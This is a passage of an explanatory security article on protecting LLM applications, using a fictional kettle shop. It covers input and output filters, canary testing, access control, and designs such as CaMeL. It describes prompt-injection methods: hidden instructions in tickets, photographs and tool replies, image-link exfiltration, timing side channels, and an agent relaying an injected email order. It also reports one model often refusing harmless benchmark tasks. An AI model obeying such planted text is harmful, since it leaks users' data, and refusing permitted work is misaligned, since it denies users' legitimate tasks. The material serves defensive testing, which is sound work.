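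According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the National Cyber Security Centre suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". In a more pessimistic post, David C argues that detection, marking and ranking all try to impose a distinction that the model doesn't make. He contrasts this with ARM processors that tag areas of memory by purpose and enforce the tags in hardware.

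The best counterexample would be a parameterised prompt, and researchers have tried to build one. IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks* describes "structured queries", which put instructions and data in separate formats and train the model to tell them apart. In initial tests, some injections succeeded much less often. The method requires fine-tuning and is hard to apply to open-ended chatbots, and attacks that use several language models to refine a prompt can still get past it. ASIDE, which gives data its own embeddings, also relies on the network learning to use that distinction.

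These results support David C's main point. The model has learned the separation, so an attacker can look for inputs where it fails, whereas a parameterised query has no such inputs. His forecast that nobody may ever fully solve the problem is less certain, because it assumes that future models will process text in the same way.

He is also worried about timing. By his account, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases, and it took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults. Companies are now adding language models to most of their software and have no equivalent default to adopt. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

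IBM points out that developers can still parameterise whatever the model sends to other programs. The shop's order lookup, for example, would then treat the model's text only as a value.

### Testing the input controls

Testers begin by listing every route by which text reaches the model. At the shop these include chat messages, tickets, uploaded files, photographs, help pages, replies from tools and remembered conversations. The classifier may be connected only to the chat window, in which case it won't catch a hostile ticket, however accurate it is. Photographs need their own test because the model may read words in a picture that a text-only filter won't check.

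OWASP advises sending indirect attacks through the same route as real untrusted data, which may require a special testing interface. Testers should confirm that the search retrieves a planted document before they judge whether the model followed its instructions. They should also try documents that rank low in the results, and forge details such as the author or date to see whether the application treats the text as more trustworthy.

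Each hostile input should have a harmless twin that resembles it, so that a filter can't pass by blocking everything unusual.

| Route | Hostile input | Harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
| Chat message | A request to ignore the shop's instructions and print them | "Please ignore my last message, I've found the receipt" |
| Support ticket | White text asking for another customer's address | White text left over from an email template |
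| Photograph | A kettle with a command to the assistant written on its label | A kettle with a printed safety warning |
| Help page | A planted order to put the customer's address in a link | Advice to staff on writing links |
| Parcel tracker's reply | A delivery note with instructions for the assistant | "Ignore the doorbell and leave the parcel at the back" |

The testers run these pairs through the filter alone and then through the whole application. Suppose they send 100 hostile tickets. The filter flags 60, and in the full test the canary leaks twice, so the model ignored 38 of the 40 attacks that the filter missed. If the shop saw only the 2% leak rate, it might think its filter was excellent and not realise how much it relied on the model. That protection could disappear as soon as the supplier replaces the model. Testing only the filter would make the application look more vulnerable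 than it is, since an attack that evades the filter doesn't necessarily cause a leak.

Masking needs a separate test, most of which doesn't involve the model. The testers run invented names, addresses and card numbers through the masking code, including numbers with spaces and addresses split over several lines, and count how many it misses. They add order numbers and product codes to see whether the code masks them by mistake. They then inspect the request sent to the model supplier and the shop's logs. If the application logs a message before masking it, the log will still contain any card numbers in the message.

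Finally, the testers measure how often the controls obstruct ordinary customers. OWASP calls this positive testing and includes the detectors in it. The shop could replay several hundred recent messages, with personal details masked, and have someone read every message the filter blocks. The sample should include complaints, long messages and every language its customers use, because a filter that rarely blocks short, polite questions could still regularly block angry people with a genuine problem.

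## The case for checking what comes out

An input filter has to recognise attacks that the shop may never have seen. An output filter has an easier task, because the shop already knows what it wants to protect. An attacker can ask for 14 Quillfeather Row in thousands of ways, but he learns the address only if the system's output identifies it.

An output check also works regardless of what caused the leak, because the leaked text appears in the reply. If an honest question about refunds brings up another customer's ticket, the input contains no attack for a filter to detect. If the model repeats a complaint it memorised in training, masking the input doesn't help because the complaint isn't there.

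Output rules are also quick to add. SC Media's *OWASP's playbook for preventing AI data leaks* cites the penetration-testing company Cobalt, which found that companies take just under 30 days on average to fix a flaw in a generative AI system. The shop could block a leak at the output the same afternoon it finds it, and keep the block until its developers fix the cause.

Some checks are very reliable because the programs that receive the output are often ordinary software. Respan notes that a browser can distinguish plain text from markup, the codes that format a page. If the application sends an answer as plain text, the browser shows an image link as a row of characters and does not load the image.

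This assumes that the check covers every output and can identify what should be kept secret from each user. The second condition is hard to meet. A customer's address should be hidden from almost everyone but her, so a filter that can't identify the logged-in user must either let every address through or hide customers' own addresses from them.

### Where OWASP puts the advice

OWASP's 2025 entry on disclosure lists no output filter among its remedies. For outputs, it suggests adding noise and keeping configuration details out of error messages. Noise suits statistics such as the average refund, but it would make the answer to "Where is my parcel?" wrong.

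OWASP's advice to inspect replies is in other entries. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* recommends defining the expected format of an output and validating it. SC Media gives the example of a model that should return a JSON object (a standard form for structured data), where anything else should raise a flag. OWASP also recommends output filters and the RAG Triad, three checks of whether the retrieved text is relevant, whether the answer is grounded in it and whether the answer fits the question. The triad measures quality and is poor at detecting leaks. If a customer asks about scalded hands and receives a stranger's complaint word for word, the reply does well on all three checks.

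OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* recommends checking the output with an independent system rather than relying on an instruction in the system prompt, because even a model trained to keep its prompt private may not always do so. According to the same entry, attackers can also infer many of the rules by watching how the application behaves. A fraudster could therefore still find the £40 refund limit by trial and error, even if a filter stops the assistant from printing it.

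OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers what other programs do with the model's text. In one scenario, a customer uses an assistant to summarise a website, and a hidden instruction on the site makes the model collect private details from the conversation, encode them and send them to an attacker's server. The remedies include validating whatever the model passes to other functions, using parameterised queries and monitoring outputs for unusual patterns.

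HITRUST, which publishes a framework of security requirements, cites OWASP's 2025 entries on prompt injection and excessive agency as sources for its requirement on output filtering. A supplier could adopt every remedy in OWASP's 2025 entry on information disclosure and still have no output filter.

### What counts as an output

The 2026 disclosure entry covers telemetry (measurements that software sends to its operators), reply length and log-probabilities, as well as tool calls, reasoning traces and logs, according to Respan. Log-probabilities show how likely the model was to produce each token. Some services return them with a list of the most likely alternatives, so if a filter removes "Quillfeather" from the answer but not from that list, the user can still read it.

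The table applies this wider definition to the shop. The checks are suggestions and do not come from OWASP.

| Output | How data could leave | A suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The model writes a stranger's address | Search the text before displaying it |
| Link or image | The address of an image contains private data, and the browser loads it | Remove images, or allow only named servers |
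| Tool call | The model puts the recall memo into a request to the parcel tracker | Accept only a parcel number in that field |
| Reasoning trace | The model's working contains a record, and the application displays or stores it | Redact it like an answer, or don't keep it |
| Retrieved passages | The application shows them as sources below the answer | Check each passage as well as the answer |
| Logs and telemetry | An analytics firm receives complete conversations | Redact before writing or sending |
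| Embeddings | A thief reconstructs text from a stolen backup | Remove secrets before computing the embeddings |
| Timing, length and log-probabilities | An observer infers hidden text from measurements | Separate stored work between customers, pad replies, return no probabilities |

A text filter can't search the last two kinds of output, because embeddings are lists of numbers and a timing attack reveals text without the server sending it. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) explains one such attack. A model's internal state for each token depends only on the tokens up to that point, so when two requests begin with the same words, the server can reuse the work it did for the first. An attacker sends a guess at the start of someone else's prompt and measures the delay. A faster reply suggests that the guess was right, and the attacker can then extend it.

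Testers need logs to trace leaks, but the logs can also expose customers' addresses. OWASP's *Input threats* allows organisations to record the arguments of tool calls as hashes, short fingerprints computed from the text. Hashing hides an address from anyone reading the log, but it also prevents testers from searching for part of that address. The shop could keep full logs in the test copy, where the customers are invented, and use hashes in production.

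### Recognising the secret

Exact matching is the simplest technique. The filter holds a list of secrets, such as the shop's own passwords, and searches each output for them. It should first remove differences in spacing, capital letters and invisible characters.

Approximate matching allows for small changes. One method counts how many single-character edits would turn one string into another, so "14 Quilfeather Row", with one letter missing, is one edit from the real address. Another counts shared runs of words. Suppose the recall memo contains the sentence "Customers must stop using the kettle because the handle may come loose". It has 12 words, so it contains eight runs of five consecutive words. A reply that contains six of them is probably a copy. But "The handle can detach, so nobody should use this kettle" reveals the same fact and contains none of those runs.

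Pattern rules find values the shop hasn't listed. Many access keys start with a fixed set of characters, and card numbers have a check digit that an output filter can use to find them, as masking code does. Names and medical details again need a trained recogniser. After finding a name, the filter must also decide whether this customer may see it.

A second language model can check whether a reply reveals the memo's contents in different words. It needs the memo or a good description of it, which creates another copy of the secret to protect. The reply may also contain an instruction aimed at the second model. Red Hat describes such filters as the most common defence against prompt injection but considers them insufficient.

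Some signs of a leak can be spotted without knowing the secret. FINOS's *User/app/model firewalling/filtering*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, suggests looking for answers that are too long, which may mean that a user has tricked the model. For example, a three-page delivery update is worth checking even if it matches none of the filter's patterns.

The strictest option is to limit the model to a fixed set of outputs. For a refund enquiry, the model could choose one of five statuses, such as "refund sent", and ordinary software could write the reply. The model then couldn't include someone else's address in the reply, but it also couldn't answer unusual questions.

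### What exact matching misses

In 2022 Daphne Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that stopped a model from reproducing its training text verbatim. Whenever the next token would have completed a forbidden run of words, the model had to choose a different one. The filter worked perfectly against verbatim copying, but the model still disclosed memorised text. It could return to the original passage after substituting one word, and small changes to the style of a request were enough to produce a near copy.

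Newer work has found differences that are harder to catch. A filter built on the book researchers' word-matching method would have let through GPT-4.1's reworked scene from *A Game of Thrones*, and a search for the original wording would have missed the records that some models translated in their reasoning. WitnessAI says simple string checks also miss encoded text.

How well an output filter protects a secret depends on whether the secret is still harmful when reworded. A thief needs the exact password, so a filter that checks for it and also decodes common encodings can protect it fairly well. The same filter is less useful for a confidential complaint about a scalded hand, because disclosing the complaint does the same harm in any wording.

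A model can also disclose information a little at a time. WitnessAI points out that refusals may quote or paraphrase the rules behind them, and that error messages and an agent's summaries of its work can reveal tool names and limits. For example, the refusal "I can't approve refunds above £40" discloses the limit. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, an article for the security company Akamai, says attackers increasingly map such tools and limits before they attack.

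A filter can confirm a secret by removing it. If a fraudster asks the assistant to list every whole amount from £30 to £50 and only £40 is missing, he knows the secret is £40. Withholding the whole reply reveals less, provided the shop uses the same neutral message for every blocked reply.

### Links, images and other programs

An address may be harmless in a customer's own chat window, but an image link that contains the address sends it to a stranger. OWASP therefore advises developers to encode output for the program that will receive it. Encoding replaces characters that have a special meaning with versions that the program only displays. In a web page, for instance, the angle bracket that begins a formatting code is displayed as an ordinary bracket.

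The same encoding won't protect every program. Many assistants write links and images in Markdown, a simple formatting language that marks them with square and round brackets. Web encoding doesn't change those brackets, so the application may still turn the Markdown into a working image. An engineer's blog post, TianPan.co's *Output As Payload* (2026), recommends removing or rewriting image tags when the application displays the answer, depending on which server they point to. The shop could go further and let the model give only a product number, with ordinary code supplying the photograph.

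In a command-line terminal, a short code can turn the text after it white, which hides it on a white background, as Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) shows. The security company's example concerns text from a tool, but a model can write such codes too. An engineer who runs an assistant in a terminal might see a harmless summary and miss the hidden line below it. According to Invicti, the 2026 entry on output handling now covers terminals and code editors that interpret these codes.

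OWASP also recommends a strict Content Security Policy, in which a website gives the browser a list of the places it may load material from. EchoLeak got round such a list by using an approved Microsoft service to relay the request. An approved server is safe only if it doesn't pass data on to other servers, so the shop should keep its list short enough to check each entry.

Restrictions on fetching can also fail. In 2026 Ayush Paul found a hole in the design of the web-fetching tool used by Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Willison had admired the design for how it avoided this kind of theft. A model that can't write its own web addresses may still leak data through the links it chooses to open. If an attacker's page offers 26 links, one for each letter, the order in which the model opens them can spell out a name.

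### Ten thousand alarms for 95 leaks

Suppose the assistant writes 1,000,000 replies, of which 100 contain a secret. A filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| Replies | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with a secret | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 without one | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The filter raises 95 + 9,999 = 10,094 alarms, of which 95, or about 0.94%, are real. Reviewing them all at 30 seconds each would take a member of staff 84 hours. The supplier could still truthfully call the filter 99% accurate, because it classifies 989,996 of the million replies correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

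For half the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only 95 of the 999,900 harmless replies, or about one in 10,500. Few tools that recognise names or paraphrases are likely to have a false-alarm rate that low.

A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose a judging model reads only the 10,094 flagged replies, keeps the flag on 90% of the real leaks and removes it from 95% of the false alarms. About 86 leaks and 500 false alarms remain flagged, so roughly one alarm in seven is real. The second check also misses nine or ten leaks, in addition to the five missed by the first.

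The first filter can still be useful even though only a small share of its alarms are real. If it acts automatically, it prevents 95 of the 100 leaks and spoils 1% of the harmless replies. A bank might accept that, but a shop with impatient customers might not. Redacting only the suspicious words would do less damage than blocking whole replies.

The figures are different for a filter that looks for an exact copy of a canary, because such a filter almost never raises a false alarm. A million replies of 2,000 characters each contain about two billion places where a 12-character code could begin. There are 4.7 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, so the chance that random text would produce the right one anywhere in those replies is less than one in a billion. If the code leaks in 100 replies and 60 of them show it intact, the filter raises 60 alarms, all of them real, and misses 40 leaks.

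This precision depends on the code being unique. The other canary in the system prompt, the £37.60 limit, could match a customer's order total, so somebody has to check the context. Among the shop's real secrets, passwords are like the code, so an exact match can safely trigger an automatic block. Names and complaints need the less certain methods, along with review.

### Replies that arrive word by word

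Most chat assistants stream their replies, displaying the text while the model is still writing it. An output filter then has to check text before the reply is complete. By the time the filter can calculate the check digit of a 16-digit card number, the user may already have the other 15 digits.

For a secret of known length, a short delay solves the problem. "14 Quillfeather Row" has 19 characters. If the application always holds back the latest 18 characters, the filter can check the complete address before its first character reaches the screen. The delay must be longer if the model might put spaces between the letters.

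Paraphrases vary in length, so a judging model may need to check a whole paragraph to detect a leak. The application could check and release one sentence at a time, though a leak spread over several sentences might get through. It could also turn off streaming only when the input contains something sensitive, such as an order record. A customer asking about her refund would wait a few seconds, while one asking about opening hours would see the answer immediately.

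Deleting text after displaying it is too late, because the customer's browser has already received the words and may have loaded an image from the unfinished answer, as it did in SearchLeak. Tool calls are easier to check because the application can wait for the complete request before it sends anything.

Streaming also leaks information to someone who can watch the network but can't read the encrypted messages. *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (Schneier, 2026) presents research that tested three countermeasures: padding messages with random data, sending tokens in batches and adding extra packets. Each made the attacks less effective, but none gave complete protection. Batching also helps the output filter by giving it more text to check at once.

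### Testing the output controls

When a model refuses an attack, the output filter goes untested because there is no leak to catch. Testers therefore need to replace the model with a small program that outputs whatever text they choose. They can then send the filter a thousand simulated leaks in an afternoon.

The testers start with the canaries unchanged, then reverse, space out, encode and translate them, and paraphrase the memo. They also spread the address over several replies, because a filter that checks each reply alone only ever checks a piece of it. The shop could fix this by having the filter check recent replies together, and the testers should then try spreading the address over a longer stretch of the conversation.

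Next, the testers put each canary into every output channel in the table that can carry text, because a filter may cover the chat window but not tool calls, or clean the answer only after the application has logged it. For links and images, they use a URL that points to their own server and look for the canary in its log. For timing, they send a long message from one account and check whether a message with the same opening gets a faster reply in another.

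Testers should prepare the harmless replies as carefully as the leaks, and include a customer's own address, an order total of £37.60, product codes that resemble access keys and a public safety notice about a real kettle. The results might look like this, though these figures are invented.

| Replies sent to the filter | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Canary unchanged | 50 | 0 missed |
| Canary reversed, spaced or encoded | 50 | 12 missed |
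| Canary translated or paraphrased | 50 | 31 missed |
| Canary spread over three replies | 50 | 50 missed |
| Harmless replies | 2,000 | 14 wrongly flagged |

Across all forms, the filter missed 93 of 200 leaks (46.5%), but that figure depends on the mix the testers chose. If they had used only unchanged canaries, it would have missed none. The report should therefore give the misses for each form separately, and list the false-alarm rate, here 14 of 2,000 (0.7%), apart from them. A single accuracy score of 95.1% wouldn't show the shop that an address split over three replies got through every time.

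## The case for enforcing access outside the model

An output filter may miss an address that the model splits across three replies. But if ordinary code decides what goes into the model's input, no prompt can extract a record that the code left out, unless the model memorised it in training.

An access rule also doesn't have to interpret text. A filter must determine whether a message is hostile or a reply reveals a secret, and both can be worded in many ways. The shop's order lookup only has to compare the account in the login session with the account that owns the order. This comparison needs no examples of attacks and works the same way in every language.

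### OWASP's version

In its 2025 entry on leaked system prompts, OWASP says the prompt should not be used to store passwords or as a security control. Suppose the shop's prompt says that managers may see fraud scores and customers may not. A customer who reads this learns very little. OWASP explains that the underlying risk is that the application has left the permission check to the model, and a customer may be able to persuade the model that she is a manager. The lookup should check her role itself and leave the fraud score out of its reply.

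The 2026 edition assumes that attackers can discover any hidden context, including the £40 refund limit. The limit can stay in the prompt if the refund program also enforces it.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP advises developers to reduce excessive agency by minimising the number of tools, their functions and their permissions. The shop's assistant needs to read orders and issue small refunds, which doesn't require a general database tool that can also delete orders.

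The tools should act with the access rights of the person asking. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre says the assistant should reach only the data it needs and only the data the user is allowed to see. The second limit alone gives the assistant too much access when the user is a member of staff. A support manager is allowed to read every complaint, but an assistant drafting one delivery notice for her needs only one order.

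### Filtering before the search or after it

A document search usually compares the embedding of a question with the embeddings of stored passages and returns the closest matches. This comparison doesn't account for who is allowed to read each passage, so another customer's complaint may be the best match for a customer's question about her refund. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* therefore recommends permission-aware stores that strictly separate the data available to different groups of users.

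Developers can apply permissions after the search or before it. Suppose the shop has indexed 50,000 passages from support tickets, and 20 of them belong to the customer asking the question. If the code filters afterwards, the search picks the ten closest passages from all 50,000, and the code then removes other customers' passages. Usually nothing will be left unless her tickets match the question better than everyone else's. The search would have to fetch about 2,500 passages to include one of hers on average. If the code filters first, the search returns the ten closest of her 20 passages.

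Filtering after the search also means that strangers' complaints may end up in the search log, or go to an outside service that re-orders the results, before the code removes them. Every new feature that uses the search needs its own copy of the filter, which a developer may forget to add. The reference site iasecref's *Execution & Tools / Vector DB* recommends storing permissions alongside the embeddings and applying them inside the query. NHI Management Group, which writes about machine identities, thinks it safest to assume that a search will eventually return too much unless it checks permission and similarity together.

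A second check is worthwhile because the permissions in the index can be out of date. If a manager restricts a document at noon and the index updates at midnight, the first filter will let the document through all afternoon. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes newer systems that check permissions again just before the retrieved text enters the model's input. Some searches also follow links from one record to another. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites a method that checks authorisation at every step, so that a public help page can't lead to a private ticket. According to the survey, controls of this kind commonly reduce speed, usefulness or search quality to some extent.

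### Tenants, passes and stored answers

If the shop's assistant runs on a platform that serves many retailers, the platform can give each retailer a separate index or keep all retailers' data in one index and label each passage. Separate indexes cost more to run, but with them a forgotten filter exposes only one retailer's data. SC Media describes a shared vector database in which one corporate client's proprietary information came up in answers to another client. Separate indexes are impractical for the thousands of customers within one shop, so the shop has to rely on labels.

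Many assistants reach the order database through a single service account whose permanent key gives access to every order. A safer design gives the assistant a temporary pass for each session. The login system issues the pass, which names the customer and allows only certain operations. It expires after, say, five minutes, so a copy found in a log the next day is useless. Ordinary code attaches the pass to each request without showing it to the model.

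A valid pass doesn't authorise every action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) distinguishes access to a system from authority to take a specific action, and advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts. Testers can try an expired pass, use one customer's pass to request another's order, and attempt a refund with a read-only pass.

Some outgoing actions, such as emailing an order record, need a person's approval. The approval screen should show the recipient and text directly from the request, because a manipulated model could write a misleading summary. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. The shop should therefore ask for approval rarely and let code handle cases that a rule can decide, such as sending an order confirmation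 only to the address on the account.

Stored answers and memories need the same separation as documents. To save money, an application may keep its answer to "Where is my refund?" and reuse it when someone asks again. If it files the answer under the question alone, the next customer who asks receives the first customer's refund details, even though the order lookup and the search both work correctly. The application has to file the answer under the customer's identity as well.

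### Two customers, one question

Suppose customers A and B each have a ticket about a late refund. The testers put the canary address, 14 Quillfeather Row, in B's ticket and have both customers ask, "What address did I give for my late refund?"

1. In the test copy, the testers switch off the permission filter and run A's question. B's ticket should appear among the results and in the retrieval log. If it doesn't appear in the results, the question is too easy a test of the filter. If it appears in the results but not in the log, the log can't prove anything.
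2. They switch the filter back on, and B asks the question. She should receive her own address. This confirms that the search works, and it also gives the application a chance to store the answer.
3. A asks the same question in the same words.
4. The testers look for the canary in A's answer, in the log of what the search returned and in the complete input to the model.

A's run passes only if the canary is absent everywhere.

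| Retrieval log for A | Answer to A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No canary | No canary | Pass, if the model's input is clean too |
| Canary | No canary | Fail: the search returned B's ticket, and something later kept the address out of the answer |
| Canary | Canary | Fail: the search returned B's ticket, and the address reached A |
| No canary | Canary | Fail: the address came by another route, such as a stored answer or a shared memory |

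The second row is the easiest to mistake for success, because the assistant can reply, "I'm sorry, I can't share another customer's details," whether or not B's ticket is in its context. A tester can distinguish the two cases only by checking the logs. If the ticket was there, B's privacy depended on the model's output. A planted instruction or a new model version could change that output, and the address might already be in the model's reasoning or a tool call.

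If the shop filters after the search, the canary may appear in the retrieval log but not in the model's input. This result still fails OWASP's test, but the report should record that the canary never reached the model.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends logging who asked, which sources the system accessed and what it returned. idvorkin-ai-tools' *Vector & Embedding Weaknesses*, a set of testing notes on a personal site, describes a similar test with a marked secret and two tenants, and also checks whether the retrieval logs would show the access afterwards. Many organisations that pass the first part of the test may fail the logging check because they log only the conversation.

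### When the model has been fooled

The two-customer test covers people who ask for data they aren't allowed to see. It can't detect an indirect injection, because the injection uses the victim's own permissions. Several designs are meant to limit the damage.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's lethal trifecta. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

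- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

The third property is wider than Willison's, since it includes actions such as issuing a refund as well as sending data out. The kettle shop's assistant has all three properties. The shop could remove access to orders for visitors who haven't logged in, and for logged-in customers it could block outside images and links and require confirmation of each refund. Similarly, the travel assistant in Meta's example reads the web and has access to the user's private details, but it asks before booking and doesn't visit addresses it has written.

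An agent can also change its configuration during a session. Meta describes an agent that starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems.

The rule is easy to apply in theory, but the labels can be wrong. In one of Meta's examples, an email assistant stays safe by reading only messages from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. Messages from a criminal who had taken over a friend's account would pass this check. Red Hat, discussing a similar scheme, warns that people can manipulate sources that were once trustworthy. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and admits that it fits badly with background tasks where nobody is available to approve actions.

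Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can meet this standard, so their six patterns restrict what an agent can do. The table applies the patterns to the shop.

| Pattern | How the shop could use it | What hostile text could still do |
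|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list, such as "show my last order", and never reads the result | Make the model pick the wrong item, if the text is in the customer's own message |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any ticket | Change the contents of an email already in the plan |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each ticket and answers only yes or no to "Is this about an injury?" | Get its own ticket counted wrongly |
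| Dual model | One model uses tools but never reads tickets; another reads tickets but has no tools | Corrupt a value that passes between them |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives | Alter the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application turns the customer's message into a database query, then deletes the message before the model writes its answer | Influence the query |

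Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the first and last patterns for a customer service chatbot. Both suit a shop where most questions are about orders and refunds, though a customer with an unusual problem would need a human.

Red Hat describes a design related to map-reduce in which unprivileged agents convert risky text into a few approved data types, such as numbers or dates, and privileged agents see only the results. This design greatly reduced successful injections in benchmarks. But the conversion discards context, which sometimes made the agents perform worse.

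### CaMeL and its price

The best-known version of "code, then execute" is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains it clearly. Suppose someone on the shop's staff asks the assistant to email a customer a summary of her ticket.

1. A privileged model reads the request, but not the ticket, and writes a short program. The program fetches the ticket, has it summarised and emails the summary to the address on the account.
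2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and writes the summary.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks those labels and allows or refuses the call.

A hidden instruction in the ticket can corrupt the summary, but it can't make the program send a second email. The labels guard against a subtler attack, in which the program takes the recipient's address from the ticket and an attacker has planted his own address there. The program then runs as planned and sends him the data, unless a policy forbids sending order records to an address from an untrusted source.

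AgentDojo, the benchmark of hijacking attacks on agents, has been the usual test. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's original results as stopping nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. Later reruns support the security result better than the task-performance result. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL's released code, and none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw, the paper's own competing system, completed 59.

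CaMeL fails some tasks because it has to write its program before it reads any data. If a ticket shows that the refund belongs to a different order, an ordinary agent can look that order up, but CaMeL can do so only if its program already covers that case. CaMeL also has to write the code that handles each tool's reply before any reply arrives, so developers must describe the format of every reply in advance.

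Stronger models plan better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. They rebuilt AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks for such systems and ran 949 attack cases on each model in each configuration. Multi-CaMeL in the table is their extension of CaMeL.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed: no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Successful attacks, in the same order |
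|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5%, 0.0%, 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1%, 0.5%, 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6%, 0.4%, 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 0.0% |

Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looks like an attack. On the 45 tasks Fable 5 didn't refuse, CaMeL reduced the model's success rate only from 91.1% to 84.4%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so for that model the benchmark measured CaMeL's drawbacks but could not show a benefit.

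The performance loss doesn't consistently shrink as models improve. On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the score by 5.4 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 21.4 for Fable 5 and 16.9 for the older GPT-4.1.

The few attacks that got past CaMeL crossed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues give the example of a request to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated this text as data. But the coordinator put the summary in its message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as instructions from its user and sent the email as well as the Slack message. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by passing instructions and data separately. The researchers call the further loss in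 performance modest, which is fair for the newest models, but GPT-4.1 lost about a third of the tasks it could still do.

All these tests ran without data policies, which matters when interpreting the low attack rates. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on MiMo-v2.5 with the policies off, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. Those attacks probably altered data rather than the plan. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its task performance collapsed. To judge a claim that CaMeL stops injections, a shop therefore needs to know which policies were on and how many ordinary requests still worked.

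The design fails even in principle when a user tells the agent to read a file and do exactly what it says, because following the file's instructions is then what the user asked for. In two trials without policies, the privileged model wrote a program that selected tools based on the file's contents. CaMeL's creators consider a similar case, in which a document gives the instructions for a payment, to be outside the threats it covers.

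Other 2026 work shows how much depends on the setting:

- *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the idea to agents that operate a whole computer. Their plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 on AgentDojo. Hostile text can't add a branch, but it can influence which one the program takes, so more branches give an attacker more to work with.
- *INFUSE* (2026) tested shell-level adaptations of CaMeL and of Progent, a system of least-privilege rules for tool calls, on five models. Neither reduced successful attacks by a distinguishable amount. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, but it is a good reason to test a product that claims to use CaMeL's approach.
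- *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that CaMeL assumes tools do what they claim to do. The shop can't assume that about a parcel tracker run by another company.

CaMeLoT adds a check before the program runs. It converts the program into a map of every possible sequence of steps and tests the map against rules about which steps must come first, such as "no order record leaves before a manager approves it". If a sequence breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends that sequence back to the model, which tries to repair the program. The shop finds out about a forbidden email before any tool has run. CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs because the map simplifies loops.

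### What access rules can't cover

Access control enforced in code still exposes data if the permissions are wrong. A folder of salary records may have been open to all staff for years without anyone noticing, and an assistant that searches with each employee's own rights will find it in seconds. Defenders of access control can fairly reply that the folder was already exposed, but the company still has to correct old permissions and index only folders that someone has reviewed. Testers can check for this problem by logging in as a new employee and asking about salaries, passwords and planned redundancies.

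Checking a user's identity doesn't stop an attacker who plants text for another user to retrieve, as in EchoLeak. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* therefore describes an identity check before retrieval as insufficient on its own. A manager's session should have tighter limits on outgoing data than a customer's because it can expose more.

Users can also work out restricted information from facts they are allowed to see. Suppose a member of staff may see a shop's total refunds for each village but not individual refunds. The total for one village was £412 yesterday and is £447 today, and she knows that only one customer there was waiting for money. She can work out that this customer received £35, even though every request she made was legitimate. The shop could hide totals for small groups or add noise to them. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* lists more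 elaborate methods for document searches, including some that make it harder to infer whether a particular document is in the collection.

Retrieval permissions don't cover memorised text either. *Permit* (2026) proposes adjusting a model's internal activity as it writes, according to what the user may see. This could cover text that never passes through a search, but the control would again depend partly on the model's behaviour. The shop would get a firmer guarantee by not training on the support chats.

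## Whether filters hold against an attacker who adapts

Access rules can't protect some secrets, such as the system prompt. For these, the kettle shop depends on filters and the model's training, and how well they work depends on the attacker. Someone who has copied an injection from a website may send it once and give up. An adaptive attacker knows or learns the defence and changes the attack in response.

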